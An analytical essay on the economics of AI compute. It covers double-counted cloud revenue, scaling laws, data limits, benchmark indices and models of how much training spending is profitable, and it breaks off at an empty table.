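Adding up the AI revenue of several companies can make demand look much larger than it is. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing to Anthropic and also resell its models (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). Suppose customers pay $100 for Claude through one of them. Anthropic records $100 of revenue, gives the cloud company a $20 fee, and spends $55 on the cloud company's computers, matching the 55% of revenue it spent on compute in the first half of 2026. The cloud company records $75 of revenue. Their combined revenue is $175, but customers paid only $100.

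The same sales can also appear in two companies' results and look like separate signs of strong demand. Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) found that sales of Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for using other companies' models, were the main reason Amazon's cloud margins rose in early 2026. Some of Amazon's growth and some of Anthropic's therefore came from the same sales.

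A cloud company's revenue may come from investors in AI developers rather than from AI's customers. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Those payments exceeded OpenAI's entire revenue, so investors must have paid for some of Microsoft's sales. This weakens the argument of the finance professor Jessica Wachter, quoted in Mint (2026), that fears about the cloud companies' spending are overblown because their customers, the model developers, have fast-growing revenue. Her argument holds only to the extent that the developers pay their bills from that revenue.

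Accounting differences also distort comparisons between the two developers. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Anthropic spent 19% of its revenue on partner fees and marketing in the first half of 2026. At that ratio, OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's annualized revenue from $68 billion to no less than about $55 billion, still more than OpenAI's.

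Counting only the developers' sales instead makes the total too low, because it leaves out what companies earn by using AI inside their own products. 李 reports that Google needs part of its new capacity for AI features in Search and YouTube, which earn money through advertising. A complete total would add what final customers pay the developers to the extra advertising and other income that AI brings to companies like Google.

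Bain derived its $2 trillion estimate of required revenue from the finances of cloud companies, but Bloomberg's *An $800 Billion Revenue Shortfall Threatens AI Future, Bain Says* (2025) presents it as the combined revenue that AI companies need. If AI companies had to pay cloud companies $2 trillion, and spent 55% of their revenue on compute as Anthropic did, they would need $3.6 trillion from their own customers.

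## Measuring what ten times more compute brings

A model trained with ten times more compute makes fewer errors when it predicts text. Fewer errors may let it do harder work, and customers may pay more for that work. Gains can diminish at one of these stages without diminishing at the next. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 36% of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82%, more than twice as many.

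### From compute to error

Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text, and their error measures how little probability they gave to the token that actually came next. The best-known scaling law for this error comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who fitted it in 2022 while developing a model called Chinchilla:

error = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. No model's error can fall below E, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms make up the avoidable error, one shrinking as the model grows and the other as the data grows.

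Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade size against data. The best mix is the point where moving a little compute from one to the other no longer helps, which happens when 0.34 × A / N^0.34 equals 0.28 × B / D^0.28. The two terms therefore keep the same proportion as the budget grows, and they must shrink at the same rate. For that, N has to grow as compute to the power 0.28 / 0.62, and D as compute to the power 0.34 / 0.62. With C for training compute, it follows that:

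avoidable error ∝ C^(−0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62) = C^(−0.154)

With ten times more compute, the developer trains a model 2.8 times larger on 3.5 times more text, and the avoidable error falls by about 30% (10^(−0.154) = 0.70). Halving the avoidable error takes about 90 times more compute. The 2035 machine is about 100 times faster than the 2030 machine, so a training run of the same length on it would roughly halve the error.

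Total error falls much less than avoidable error. If E is 1.7 and the avoidable error is 0.25, roughly the values for Chinchilla, ten times more compute lowers the total from 1.95 to 1.88, or about 4%. The same improvement can therefore be reported as 4% of total error or 30% of avoidable error.

Returns diminish, since each further cut takes ten times as much compute as the one before. But under the formula, returns never stop entirely, provided the developer can keep finding data.

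### When the text runs out

Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* estimates how soon natural text will run short. Chinchilla's best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter, and Meta measured 40 for its largest Llama 3 model. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. They get more out of the same compute but need more text. For a model that uses one in 32 of its parameters for each token, Nesov estimates the best ratio at about 240 tokens per active parameter.

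At that ratio, a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP, the size he expected the Abilene site to allow in 2026, needs 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion before filtering, and two leading open models of 2025 were trained on 36 and 40 trillion. The same calculation gives about 2,500 trillion tokens for a 300-day run on the 2030 machine and 25,000 trillion for one on the 2035 machine. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that one developer could obtain 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030. The figure for the 2030 machine falls within that range, but the figure for the 2035 machine is above it.

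Developers can train on the same text several times. In experiments that Nesov cites, using text five times worked almost as well as having five times as much new text, and up to 15 repetitions still helped somewhat. But 100 trillion good tokens repeated 15 times would not be enough for the 2030 machine. The experiments used datasets of less than 1 trillion tokens, and a reader of the essay suspects that repetition helps less with very large datasets, because they already contain the same ideas many times in different words.

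In the Chinchilla formula, the data term makes up 55% of the avoidable error at the best mix of model size and training data. If a shortage stops the data from growing, that part of the error stays the same, and extra compute can reduce only the rest, by making the model larger.

| Compute | Avoidable error left if data keeps growing | Avoidable error left if data is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times more | 70% | 75% |
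| 100 times more | 49% | 64% |
| 1,000 times more | 35% | 59% |

So a data shortage would hardly affect the next tenfold increase in compute, but it would remove much of the benefit of later ones.

Other data may be able to substitute for ordinary text. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, suggests that models could generate their own training data by acting in simulations and in the real world. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that more compute for initial training still improves models, but lists data among the bottlenecks that could slow progress by 2030. The Chinchilla exponents describe ordinary text and may be better or worse for other kinds of data.

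### From error to ability

Developers measure what a model can do with benchmarks, which are sets of test questions or tasks. A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of difficulty, so comparing models over several years takes many of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model an ability a, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope s:

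score = σ(s × (a − d))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the fit can rank two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

The formula also shows why people who look only at the score often conclude that progress has stopped when the test has become too easy. If s × (a − d) rises in equal steps from 0 to 2, 4 and 6, the score goes from 50% to 88%, 98% and 99.8%. Three equal gains in ability therefore add 38, 10 and less than 2 percentage points.

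Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, makes this mistake with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. He fits an S-curve that levels off near 95% and finds that a tenfold increase in compute, which once added 12 percentage points, will soon add less than one. Any curve with a ceiling flattens near the top, but he takes the flattening as a limit on what scaling can achieve. Claude 4.1, one of the two models that determine his curve, dates from August 2025. By June 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 18 points higher than Claude 4.1 on the much broader index described below. Shukla also applies Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 directly to compute, but that exponent is for the number of parameters, and the one for compute is less than half as large.

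A new and very hard benchmark can lead to the opposite mistake. Scores stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply as models reach the steep part of the curve, which can look like a sudden acceleration in progress.

### Separating compute from better methods

The Epoch Capabilities Index rescales the ability scores of Ho and colleagues so that GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen in a nearly straight line by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, appeared in September 2024. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses 15 points a year.

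Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs has multiplied by about 4.2 each year. A logarithmic relation would produce a constant gain for each such multiplication, and if compute were responsible for the whole gain, a tenfold increase would add about 22 points. But training methods have also improved steadily over the same years, so their effect is hard to separate from that of compute.

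One way to separate them is to compare models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way at the same time. Ho and colleagues did this for three generations of Meta's Llama models and found that ability rises by 0.168 units for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Ten times more compute therefore adds 0.168 × 2.3 = 0.39 units, or about 9 index points. Analyzing each generation separately gives 7 to 11 points.

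Today's index scores allow a cruder check. The largest Llama 2 model has ten times the parameters of the smallest, was trained on the same text, and scores 15 points higher. The largest Llama 3.1 model is 51 times the size of the smallest and scores 14 points higher, or 8 points per tenfold increase in size. A reasonable range is 7 to 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a central estimate of 9.

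Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, and they attribute about 0.3 of that to better methods. Compute, which grew 4.2-fold a year, accounts for the other 0.24. By the same split, compute contributes about 6 of the index's 14 points a year and better methods about 8. At this rate, better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given ability about sixfold each year (e^(0.297 / 0.168) = 5.9).

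Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain are very uncertain, ranging from a factor of 1, meaning no gain, to a factor of 50. The Llama models are also fairly small and predate reasoning models. Some new methods may work well only at large scale, but Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test this. If they do, part of the gain that Ho and colleagues attribute to methods would have been impossible without more compute.

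GPT-4.5 is an example of how much methods matter. By Nesov's estimates, OpenAI trained it with perhaps 15 times the compute of GPT-4. It scored 137.6 on the index in February 2025, 11 points more than GPT-4 had scored two years earlier. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had reached 142.7 two months before that. The Chinese developer DeepSeek gained almost 7 points within a month by training its V3 model to reason, without making it larger. Epoch AI finds that the best models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, less than half the later pace, and the long-run trend in training compute has no jump that would explain the difference.

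It is therefore fair to call the relation between compute and ability roughly logarithmic over a 10- to 50-fold range within a model family. The index alone cannot show that this will hold over the next hundredfold increase. If it does, the 2035 machine's extra speed over the 2030 machine would add about 18 points, or a little more than a year of progress at the 2024 to 2026 pace.

Whether 18 points is a lot depends on the unit. Ho and colleagues also compared their ability scores with time horizons, the length of task an AI system completes at a given success rate. Ten times more compute raises ability by 0.39 units, which corresponds to tasks about four times as long. Returns that are logarithmic in index points can therefore be much steeper in hours of human work.

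### Reasoning and its running cost

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. This gives developers two more ways to use compute. They can run more RL during training, or let the model reason longer each time someone uses it. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that both take a lot of compute to improve a model.

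Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Letting the model reason 100 times longer raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning (RL) raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute. Later models fit the pattern. OpenAI used about ten times more RL compute for o3 than for o1, and o3 needs about a third as many tokens to match o1's results.

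Ord then uses older estimates to compare this with pre-training, the initial training on text. To match 100 times more pre-training, a model would have to reason about 1,000 times longer, or its developer would have to use about 1,000,000 times more RL.

RL still seemed inexpensive at first because developers were spending almost nothing on it. If RL adds 1% to the cost of pre-training, ten times more RL raises the total only from 1.01 to 1.1 times that cost. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, as xAI indicated for Grok 4 in July 2025, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11, or 5.5 times. After that, each tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by almost ten. Longer reasoning avoids this limit, but the developer pays for it with every answer. In one early example, a reasoning model used about 30 times more tokens than the model it probably came from.

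Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes how long the cost will last and how reliable the 10,000 figure is. OpenAI's charts contain few data points, and better algorithms can make RL much more productive. In one study at a much smaller scale, one RL method improved more than twice as fast with compute as another. Epoch AI also objects that the charts have no numbers on the compute axis, but this objection is weaker because Ord found a version with relative numbers that confirms the hundredfold range.

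The record on the index rose from 153.1 in November 2025, when Ord wrote, to 162.5 in June 2026, slightly faster than the trend. This is consistent with his argument, because he expected another jump or two before RL stopped being a cheap way to improve models, and because the index doesn't account for the cost of each answer. Five of the 13 record-holders since September 2024 are "pro" versions of OpenAI models, which use more compute per answer. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 3 points higher than the ordinary GPT-5.5.

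If Ord is right, a machine's owner would earn less from one enormous training run and would need more capacity for serving customers. The need for more capacity could raise demand for chips if customers pay for the longer reasoning. But it would weaken the case for putting 288 GW into a single machine, since a company can serve customers from many separate sites.

### Cheaper abilities and a dearer frontier

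Epoch AI's main reply to Ord is that any given ability soon becomes cheap. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given ability generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

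Other estimates are higher. Genewein and colleagues cite one of a factor of 13 a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that prices fell by factors of 9 to 900 a year, including 40 for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. That analysis compares prices per token, so it doesn't count the extra tokens that reasoning models use. The fastest declines were also recent and may not last. Benchmarks in general probably overstate what cheap models can do, because developers often train small models to imitate large ones, and these models tend to do better on tests than in unfamiliar work.

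Genewein and colleagues also give a cautious estimate, multiplying hardware gains of 1.5 times a year by algorithmic gains of 3 times a year and rounding the result down to 4. Even at that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of compute today would need about $250,000 worth in six years.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running a benchmark with the best available models has stayed flat or risen, because these models are larger and reason for longer. One record result on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, reportedly cost $3,000 to run.

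These two trends affect a machine's owner in opposite ways. Suppose the price of a fixed ability falls fivefold in a year. Better software accounts for a factor of 3.6, and the owner can use that software to get more work from the same machine. If customers buy all the extra work, the owner's income falls only by the 29% a year due to cheaper chips. If they don't, it falls further. The owner can avoid this loss only by selling something better, and offering the best performance takes more compute per answer.

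### From ability to revenue

AI Futures Project estimates that the leading AI company's annualized revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. It fits an exponential curve, so each further 15 points would multiply revenue by ten. It warns that the relation may not be exponential and that the curve leaves out other causes of revenue growth, such as profit margins and the share of compute that serves customers. It also expects revenue growth to slow soon, from about tenfold a year to five- to sevenfold.

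The revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic allow a rough test. The table compares each company's 2025 revenue with its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and its best model in mid-2025 with its best in mid-2026. The last row uses the highest score of any company.

| | Growth in revenue | Gain in index points | Points per tenfold increase in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4.6 billion to $68 billion (15 times) | 19.5 | 17 |
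| OpenAI | $13.1 billion to $40 billion (3 times) | 14.2 | 29 |
| Both together | $17.7 billion to $108 billion (6 times) | 15.0 | 19 |

Anthropic's figure is close to the estimate of 15 points, but OpenAI needed almost twice as many. Part of Anthropic's growth probably came from overtaking a competitor, which cannot happen to every company at once, so the combined figure of 19 is a better guide to what ability is worth to the industry. Even so, two companies and little more than a year of data are too little to establish a general rule. Revenue and ability both rose quickly over this period, but so did the number of people who had heard of AI and the number of programs built on it, which may explain some of the revenue growth.

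The relation also has to weaken at some point. If the index kept rising by 14 points a year, and every 15 points still went with a tenfold increase in revenue, revenue would multiply by more than 40,000 in five years. Starting from $108 billion, it would grow to many times the size of the world economy.

Over a shorter range, the second and third curves can be combined to estimate roughly how much revenue would grow with ten times more compute. That much compute brings about 9 index points. If revenue grows tenfold per 15 points, a 9-point gain multiplies revenue by 4. If tenfold growth takes 29 points, as at OpenAI, the same gain multiplies revenue by 2. Using the full range of 7 to 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, revenue would multiply by between 1.7 and 10.

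On the central figures, the 2035 machine would be 100 times as fast as the 2030 machine, which would multiply revenue by 4 to 16 through better models alone. Its capital and power would cost 32 times as much, so for revenue to keep pace, the owner would also need more customers or better methods. Better methods could easily make up the difference if they keep adding 8 points a year. But they would also raise a smaller machine's revenue, so they are a weak reason to build a larger one. A fuller profit model is needed to estimate how far a developer should go before the extra revenue no longer covers the extra training cost.

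Customers will keep paying a developer only if AI earns or saves them more than it costs. The evidence on this is much thinner than that on benchmarks, even for programming, where companies use AI most intensively. In an internal Anthropic survey of April 2026, which AI Futures Project cites, staff estimated on average that AI made them four times as fast. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measured a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thinks its figure is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees, on the other hand, have reasons to overrate their own product. Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, settles on a factor of 2.

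Faster coding also doesn't bring an equal rise in finished products, because someone still has to decide what to build, review it, test it and sell it. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it four times as fast, the project takes 62.5% as long as before, and the company finishes 1.6 times as many projects. Even infinitely fast coding would only double its output. A better model is worth much more to the company once it can also do the other half of the work.

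## Finding how much training spending would be profitable

A developer maximizes profit by enlarging its training runs until the last dollar of training brings in just one more dollar from customers. A machine can earn back its whole cost and still be too large to maximize profit, because the last billions spent on it may bring in less than they cost. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) combines scaling laws with the economics of a single firm to estimate how spending on training large language models (LLMs), the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, should grow.

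### Customers, quality and price

The model has one developer and no competitors. The developer chooses the number of parameters n, the number of training tokens d, and the number of tokens t that it sells to customers. The quality q of its model is roughly the inverse of the avoidable error, so doubling quality means halving that error, which takes about 100 times more compute. Hao and Merrill replace the full scaling law with a simpler rule:

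q = the smaller of a × n^α and b × d^α

The exponent α is about 0.3, and a and b describe how efficiently the training methods use parameters and data. Under this rule, a larger model is no better unless it also gets more data.

Each customer has a quality threshold and pays nothing for a model below it. A student may accept a model that is usually right, while a hospital may need one that is almost never wrong. The exponent γ describes how these thresholds are spread, and determines how demand grows with quality:

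f(q) = (1 − q^(−γ)) / γ, or ln q if γ = 0

| γ | How demand grows | f at q = 2 | f at q = 4 | f at q = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | equally with every equal step in quality | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 0 | equally with every doubling of quality | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| 1 | ever more slowly, up to a ceiling of 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

Hao and Merrill don't allow γ below −1, because they assume that AI resembles other technologies, where each improvement is worth no more than the last. Price and profit follow from f:

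price per token = ω × f(q) − δ × t

profit = price × t − (6 × n × d + 2 × n × t) / E

ω and δ are constants that describe the market, and E is the number of FLOP a dollar buys. Training takes 6 × n × d FLOP, and serving takes 2 × n FLOP for each token sold. If the developer picks the most profitable t for its model, its gross profit (revenue minus the cost of serving) is (ω × f(q) − 2n/E)² / 4δ. The numerator is squared because a better model lets the developer both charge more per token and sell more tokens.

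### Published limits on profitable growth

Hao and Merrill then work out how fast the best training budget can grow as chips and training methods improve. If data is plentiful and γ is not 0, the budget grows each year by a factor of at most:

1.37^((1 − 0.3γ) / (1 + 0.3γ)) × 3^(−γ / (1 + 0.3γ))

The 1.37 is the yearly gain in FLOP per dollar and the 3 is the yearly gain in the efficiency of training methods, both from Epoch AI. The published limit is 7.59 for γ = −1, although the formula gives 8.6. A separate formula gives 4.11 for γ = 0, which they consider a reasonable default.

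Epoch AI estimates that training compute is actually growing by a factor of 5 each year. That is above 4.11, and the general formula gives 5 only when γ = −0.77. Hao and Merrill conclude that training spending is growing too fast to be profitable for most values of γ, but not if demand rises almost in proportion to quality.

This comparison appears to mix units, because the limits apply to growth in dollars while the figure of 5 is growth in FLOP. Each dollar buys 1.37 times as many FLOP as it did a year earlier, so spending grew by a factor of only 5 / 1.37 = 3.65 a year. Genewein and colleagues make the same distinction, splitting compute growth of about 4x a year into 2.5x from more spending and 1.5x from better hardware. Spending growth of 3.65 is below the limit of 4.11, and the break-even γ moves to −0.62. If the correction holds, Hao and Merrill have not shown that spending is growing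 too fast in their default case.

They would not have shown that it is profitable either. An upper limit rules out faster growth, but the best rate could be anywhere below it. The limit at γ = 0 is also very loose. For γ just below 0, the general formula gives a limit of 1.37 instead of 4.11, and such a tiny change in demand cannot cut the actual profitable growth rate by two-thirds.

The efficiency figure, by contrast, makes the limits too high. A threefold gain normally means that a developer needs a third of the compute to reach the same quality. In the model, the compute needed for a given quality falls as (a × b)^(1/α), so a threefold saving means that a × b grows by a factor of 3^0.3, or 1.39, a year. Hao and Merrill let it grow by a factor of 3. Using 1.39 lowers the limits to 2.9 for γ = −1 and 1.9 for γ = 0, and spending growth of 3.65 exceeds both. With the sixfold yearly efficiency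 gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, the limits would be 3.9 and 2.3, and spending growth would exceed only the second. The verdict changes with every reasonable correction, so the published limits are a weak guide to whether current spending is excessive.

### The best training budget

The profit function also leads to a simpler rule that gives the best budget itself instead of a limit. Let ε be the percentage by which gross profit rises when training compute rises by 1%. If C is the training budget, an extra dollar of training brings in ε × gross profit / C. This equals one dollar when:

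best training budget = ε × gross profit

If ε is 0.3, the developer should spend 30% of its gross profit on training. If ε is 1 or more, every increase in training pays for itself and the best budget has no limit. As long as ε stays constant, the best budget grows each year by:

(efficiency gain × hardware gain)^(ε / (1 − ε))

In Hao and Merrill's model, ε is about −0.3 × γ when γ is negative, quality is high, and serving costs little relative to the price. At γ = 0, the best budget rises only with the logarithm of quality, so it doesn't keep growing by a steady percentage.

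The table applies the rule with an efficiency gain of 3 and a hardware gain of 1.37. The last two columns assume that two-thirds of a machine's yearly cost goes to training and research, as it does at Anthropic.

| Ten times more compute multiplies gross profit by | ε | γ | Best growth in training spending per year | Yearly gross profit that justifies the 2030 machine | Yearly gross profit that justifies the 2035 machine |
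|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | −1.0 | 1.8 | $228 billion | $7.3 trillion |
| 3 | 0.48 | −1.6 | 3.6 | $144 billion | $4.6 trillion |
| 4 | 0.60 | −2.0 | 8.5 | $114 billion | $3.7 trillion |

Growing spending 3.65 times a year would therefore be about right if ten times more compute triples gross profit. The revenue and index scores of OpenAI and Anthropic happen to give the same multiple. Ten times more compute adds 9 index points, and a tenfold increase in revenue corresponds to 19 points, so ten times more compute would triple revenue.

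Anthropic's accounts provide a separate check. In the first half of 2026, its gross profit, meaning revenue minus the cost of serving customers, was about $13.9 billion. It spent at least 42% of that on compute for other purposes. That share maximizes profit if ten times as much compute multiplies gross profit by 2.7. If partner fees and marketing also count as costs of serving customers, the share is 55% and the multiple is 3.5.

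So current spending looks defensible, but only narrowly. Some of the revenue growth came from people hearing about AI for the first time, but the calculation attributes it to better models. If ten times more compute only doubles gross profit, spending should grow by a factor of 1.8 a year. It could still grow by a factor of 3.65 if the market expanded, but the gross profit from a model of fixed quality would then have to rise by about 60% a year, while prices for any fixed ability have been falling steeply.

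A multiple of 3 is also outside the range that Hao and Merrill allow, since it requires a γ of −1.6. They might reply that such strong demand cannot last, which is a serious objection for the 2035 machine. Anthropic's gross profit in the third quarter of 2026 was around $58 billion a year, if serving took the same share of revenue as before. A gross profit two and a half times as large would justify the 2030 machine, but the 2035 machine would need one about 80 times as large, or $4.6 trillion a year. Long before a developer earned that much, it would have won most of its potential customers, and ε would fall.

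### If data or hardware stops improving

Once a developer has used all the data it can get, that data limits the size of the best training run, because model size and data must grow together. Hao and Merrill find that the best training budget is proportional to D² / E, where D is the number of tokens available and E is the amount of compute a dollar buys. If the data supply stops growing, the best run needs the same compute every year, and cheaper chips reduce its price by 27% a year. For spending to keep growing 3.65 times a year, the data supply would have to grow 2.2 times a year.

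This result is too pessimistic, because the simplified rule gives no benefit from extra parameters once data runs out. Under the full scaling law, a developer with fixed data and 100 times more compute can still cut the avoidable error by about a third. A data shortage would therefore make larger runs less profitable, but some growth in spending could still be profitable.

Hardware could also stop improving. The AI researcher Tim Dettmers argued in a 2025 blog post, *Why AGI will not happen*, that physical limits will probably stall gains in computing per dollar and so restrict how far developers can scale their models. Hao and Merrill test this case by holding E constant, which makes their limits 4.66 for γ = −1 and 3 for γ = 0. Both limits are below the current growth rate of 5, so Hao and Merrill agree with Dettmers that this rate would be unprofitable.

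Here a comparison with 5 is fair only if developers keep increasing FLOP fivefold a year, which would then require spending to grow fivefold a year too. If they instead kept raising spending 3.65 times a year, growth would stay below 4.66. In the middle row of the table above, a hardware stall lowers the best growth rate from 3.6 to 2.7. Under this model, a stall slows the growth of profitable spending but doesn't stop it, if training methods keep improving.

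Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, takes the opposite view. In a 2025 blog post, *Three Observations*, he wrote that he saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future". He argued that a given level of AI becomes about ten times cheaper every year, which leads to much more use, and that its social and economic value grows faster than exponentially as intelligence rises in equal steps. Hao and Merrill point out that Altman has an obvious interest in this claim, and that the claim is hard to define. But they find exponential investment consistent with their model if hardware or training methods keep improving exponentially and data doesn't run out.

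Altman's argument about value is weaker than his argument about cost. An investor earns only the part of the value that customers pay for. If competition passes most of a cheaper model's benefits on to its users, AI can be worth far more to society each year without making a larger training run profitable.

### GATE and the $25 trillion answer

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, measures value to society instead of profit, and gives a far larger figure for optimal investment. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that under the model's default settings, the optimal investment in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The five largest American technology companies spent $381 billion on capital expenditure that year, about 1.5% of that amount.

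*GATE* (2025), the technical paper, describes a feedback loop. Investment buys chips and research, which increase "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the economy's tasks and do each one more cheaply. The resulting output pays for more investment. In the model, an imaginary planner divides world output each year among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and two kinds of research, to maximize the value people get from consumption over many decades.

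A rough calculation shows why the planner invests so much. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do every job would produce much of that value. Getting it in ten years instead of eleven would be worth up to $31 trillion today at GATE's 5% discount rate. By this reasoning, even $25 trillion would be worth spending to get it a year sooner. A company that expected to collect a tenth of the benefit would pay at most $3 trillion.

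Several assumptions are essential to this result:

- The planner knows in advance how much compute it takes to automate each share of tasks, and any task becomes automatable with enough compute.
- AI can replace people at physical work without robots or other equipment.
- The planner counts all the benefits to society, whoever receives them.
- Building faster costs more, but no project has a minimum construction time.

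Potlogea and Ho, who both helped build GATE, relaxed some of these assumptions. They gave the planner a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks, and made it underestimate the returns to research by a factor of 10. Investment fell only from 24% to about 15% of world output. Underestimating the returns to research barely changed the 2025 figure on its own, but that change applies only to research, so it doesn't test what would happen if the owner of the chips could collect only a small share of the benefits.

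The model's developers also doubt its numbers. Epoch AI's announcement post, *GATE* (2025), describes an immediate investment of nearly $20 trillion a year as unrealistic and attributes it partly to the missing robots. Epoch AI's guide to the model says the results depend on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch's forecasts. Potlogea and Ho consider the model's prediction of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

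In their Epoch AI essay on lead times, Edelman and Ho call the $25 trillion figure dubious because investors will invest in steps, since they could lose enormous sums by overestimating the returns. They also note that investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief when Altman tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024.

Potlogea and Ho still regard the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That may be true for society as a whole, but the result is little help in judging whether a $200 billion or $5 trillion machine would be profitable for its owner, because GATE contains no companies, prices or interest rates.

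### What current investment implies about expectations

In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) assume that managers invest only what they expect to earn back, and calculate how productive AI must be for the current build-out to make sense.

The calculation starts with the capital that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle owned before the boom. In 2022 the five had capital expenditure of $155 billion. If a quarter of their capital wears out each year and this spending only replaced what wore out, they owned $155 billion / 0.25 = $620 billion of capital.

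In the economic model that Wachter and Wachter use, the best amount of capital is proportional to the sector's productivity. If productivity rises m times, the companies want m times as much capital. They must pay for the increase and also replace what wears out, at the old level for one year and at the new level for three:

spending in 2024–2027 = 620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75 × m)

The companies spent $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter put the 2026 total at $755 billion, mostly from company forecasts, and estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. The four years total $2,452 billion, which gives m = 2.7. About half of the money goes to replacing worn-out equipment at the new, higher level.

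The 2.7 is therefore how much managers, judging by their spending, believe the AI sector's productivity has already risen. It is not a forecast for the whole economy or a measurement of what AI has achieved. Changing some of the inputs changes the number only modestly. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, m would be 2.4, and if equipment lasted five years instead of four, it would be 2.5.

The starting point matters more, because the $155 billion includes Amazon's warehouses and other ordinary investment. If half of it had nothing to do with AI and continued each year, m would be 4.4. The value of m also varies widely when the formula is applied to each company separately. It is 2.0 for Amazon, 3.1 for Alphabet and 6.1 for Oracle. They all sell into the same boom, so part of the difference probably reflects hopes of taking customers from one another.

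Wachter and Wachter discuss several ways the inference could fail. Managers may be caught up in a bubble, like the companies that laid too much optical fiber in the late 1990s. They may be in a race, each building as if it will win, so that together they build too much. Some spending may anticipate future breakthroughs, in which case managers believe the rise so far is smaller. A company protecting a monopoly would invest less than its productivity justifies, so the true rise would be larger than 2.7. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* similarly treats investment as a good measure of what companies believe but a much less direct measure of productivity.

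This argument cannot show that the spending is profitable, because it assumes that the companies are not destroying value. But it does predict that the AI sector's yearly output will rise from $870 billion to about $2.3 trillion once the new capital is in place at the end of 2027. That prediction can be checked against revenue. The sector includes advertising and other established businesses, but $1.5 trillion of extra output is still a demanding target when OpenAI and Anthropic together take in $108 billion a year.

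In their model, Wachter and Wachter give AI a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold jump in 2029 and again in 2030. They chose 50% to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, not because of evidence for it. The last column converts their capital to power at $50 billion per GW.

| Further jumps | Assumed probability | Yearly AI investment afterwards | AI capital | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | $441 billion | $1.8 trillion | 35 GW |
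| One | 50% | $1.2 trillion | $4.7 trillion | 95 GW |
| Two | 25% | $3.2 trillion | $12.8 trillion | 255 GW |

If no further jump comes, profitable investment falls 60% below the 2027 estimate, even though the first jump was real. A boom can therefore end in a sharp drop in spending even if no one was wrong about AI. The capacity in every row is enough for the 2030 machine, although with no further jumps the machine would take up a quarter of it. The 288 GW machine would exceed the capacity even in the last row. Wachter and Wachter get 1,020 GW for that row, but only because they assume $12.5 billion per GW, which is about the price of the buildings without the computers.

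### What the models leave out

All three models omit or simplify competition, AI that speeds up research, and construction delays. The table shows how each omission probably affects the result.

| Omission | Hao and Merrill: profitable training spending | *GATE*: best investment for society | Wachter and Wachter: productivity implied by spending |
|---|---|---|---|
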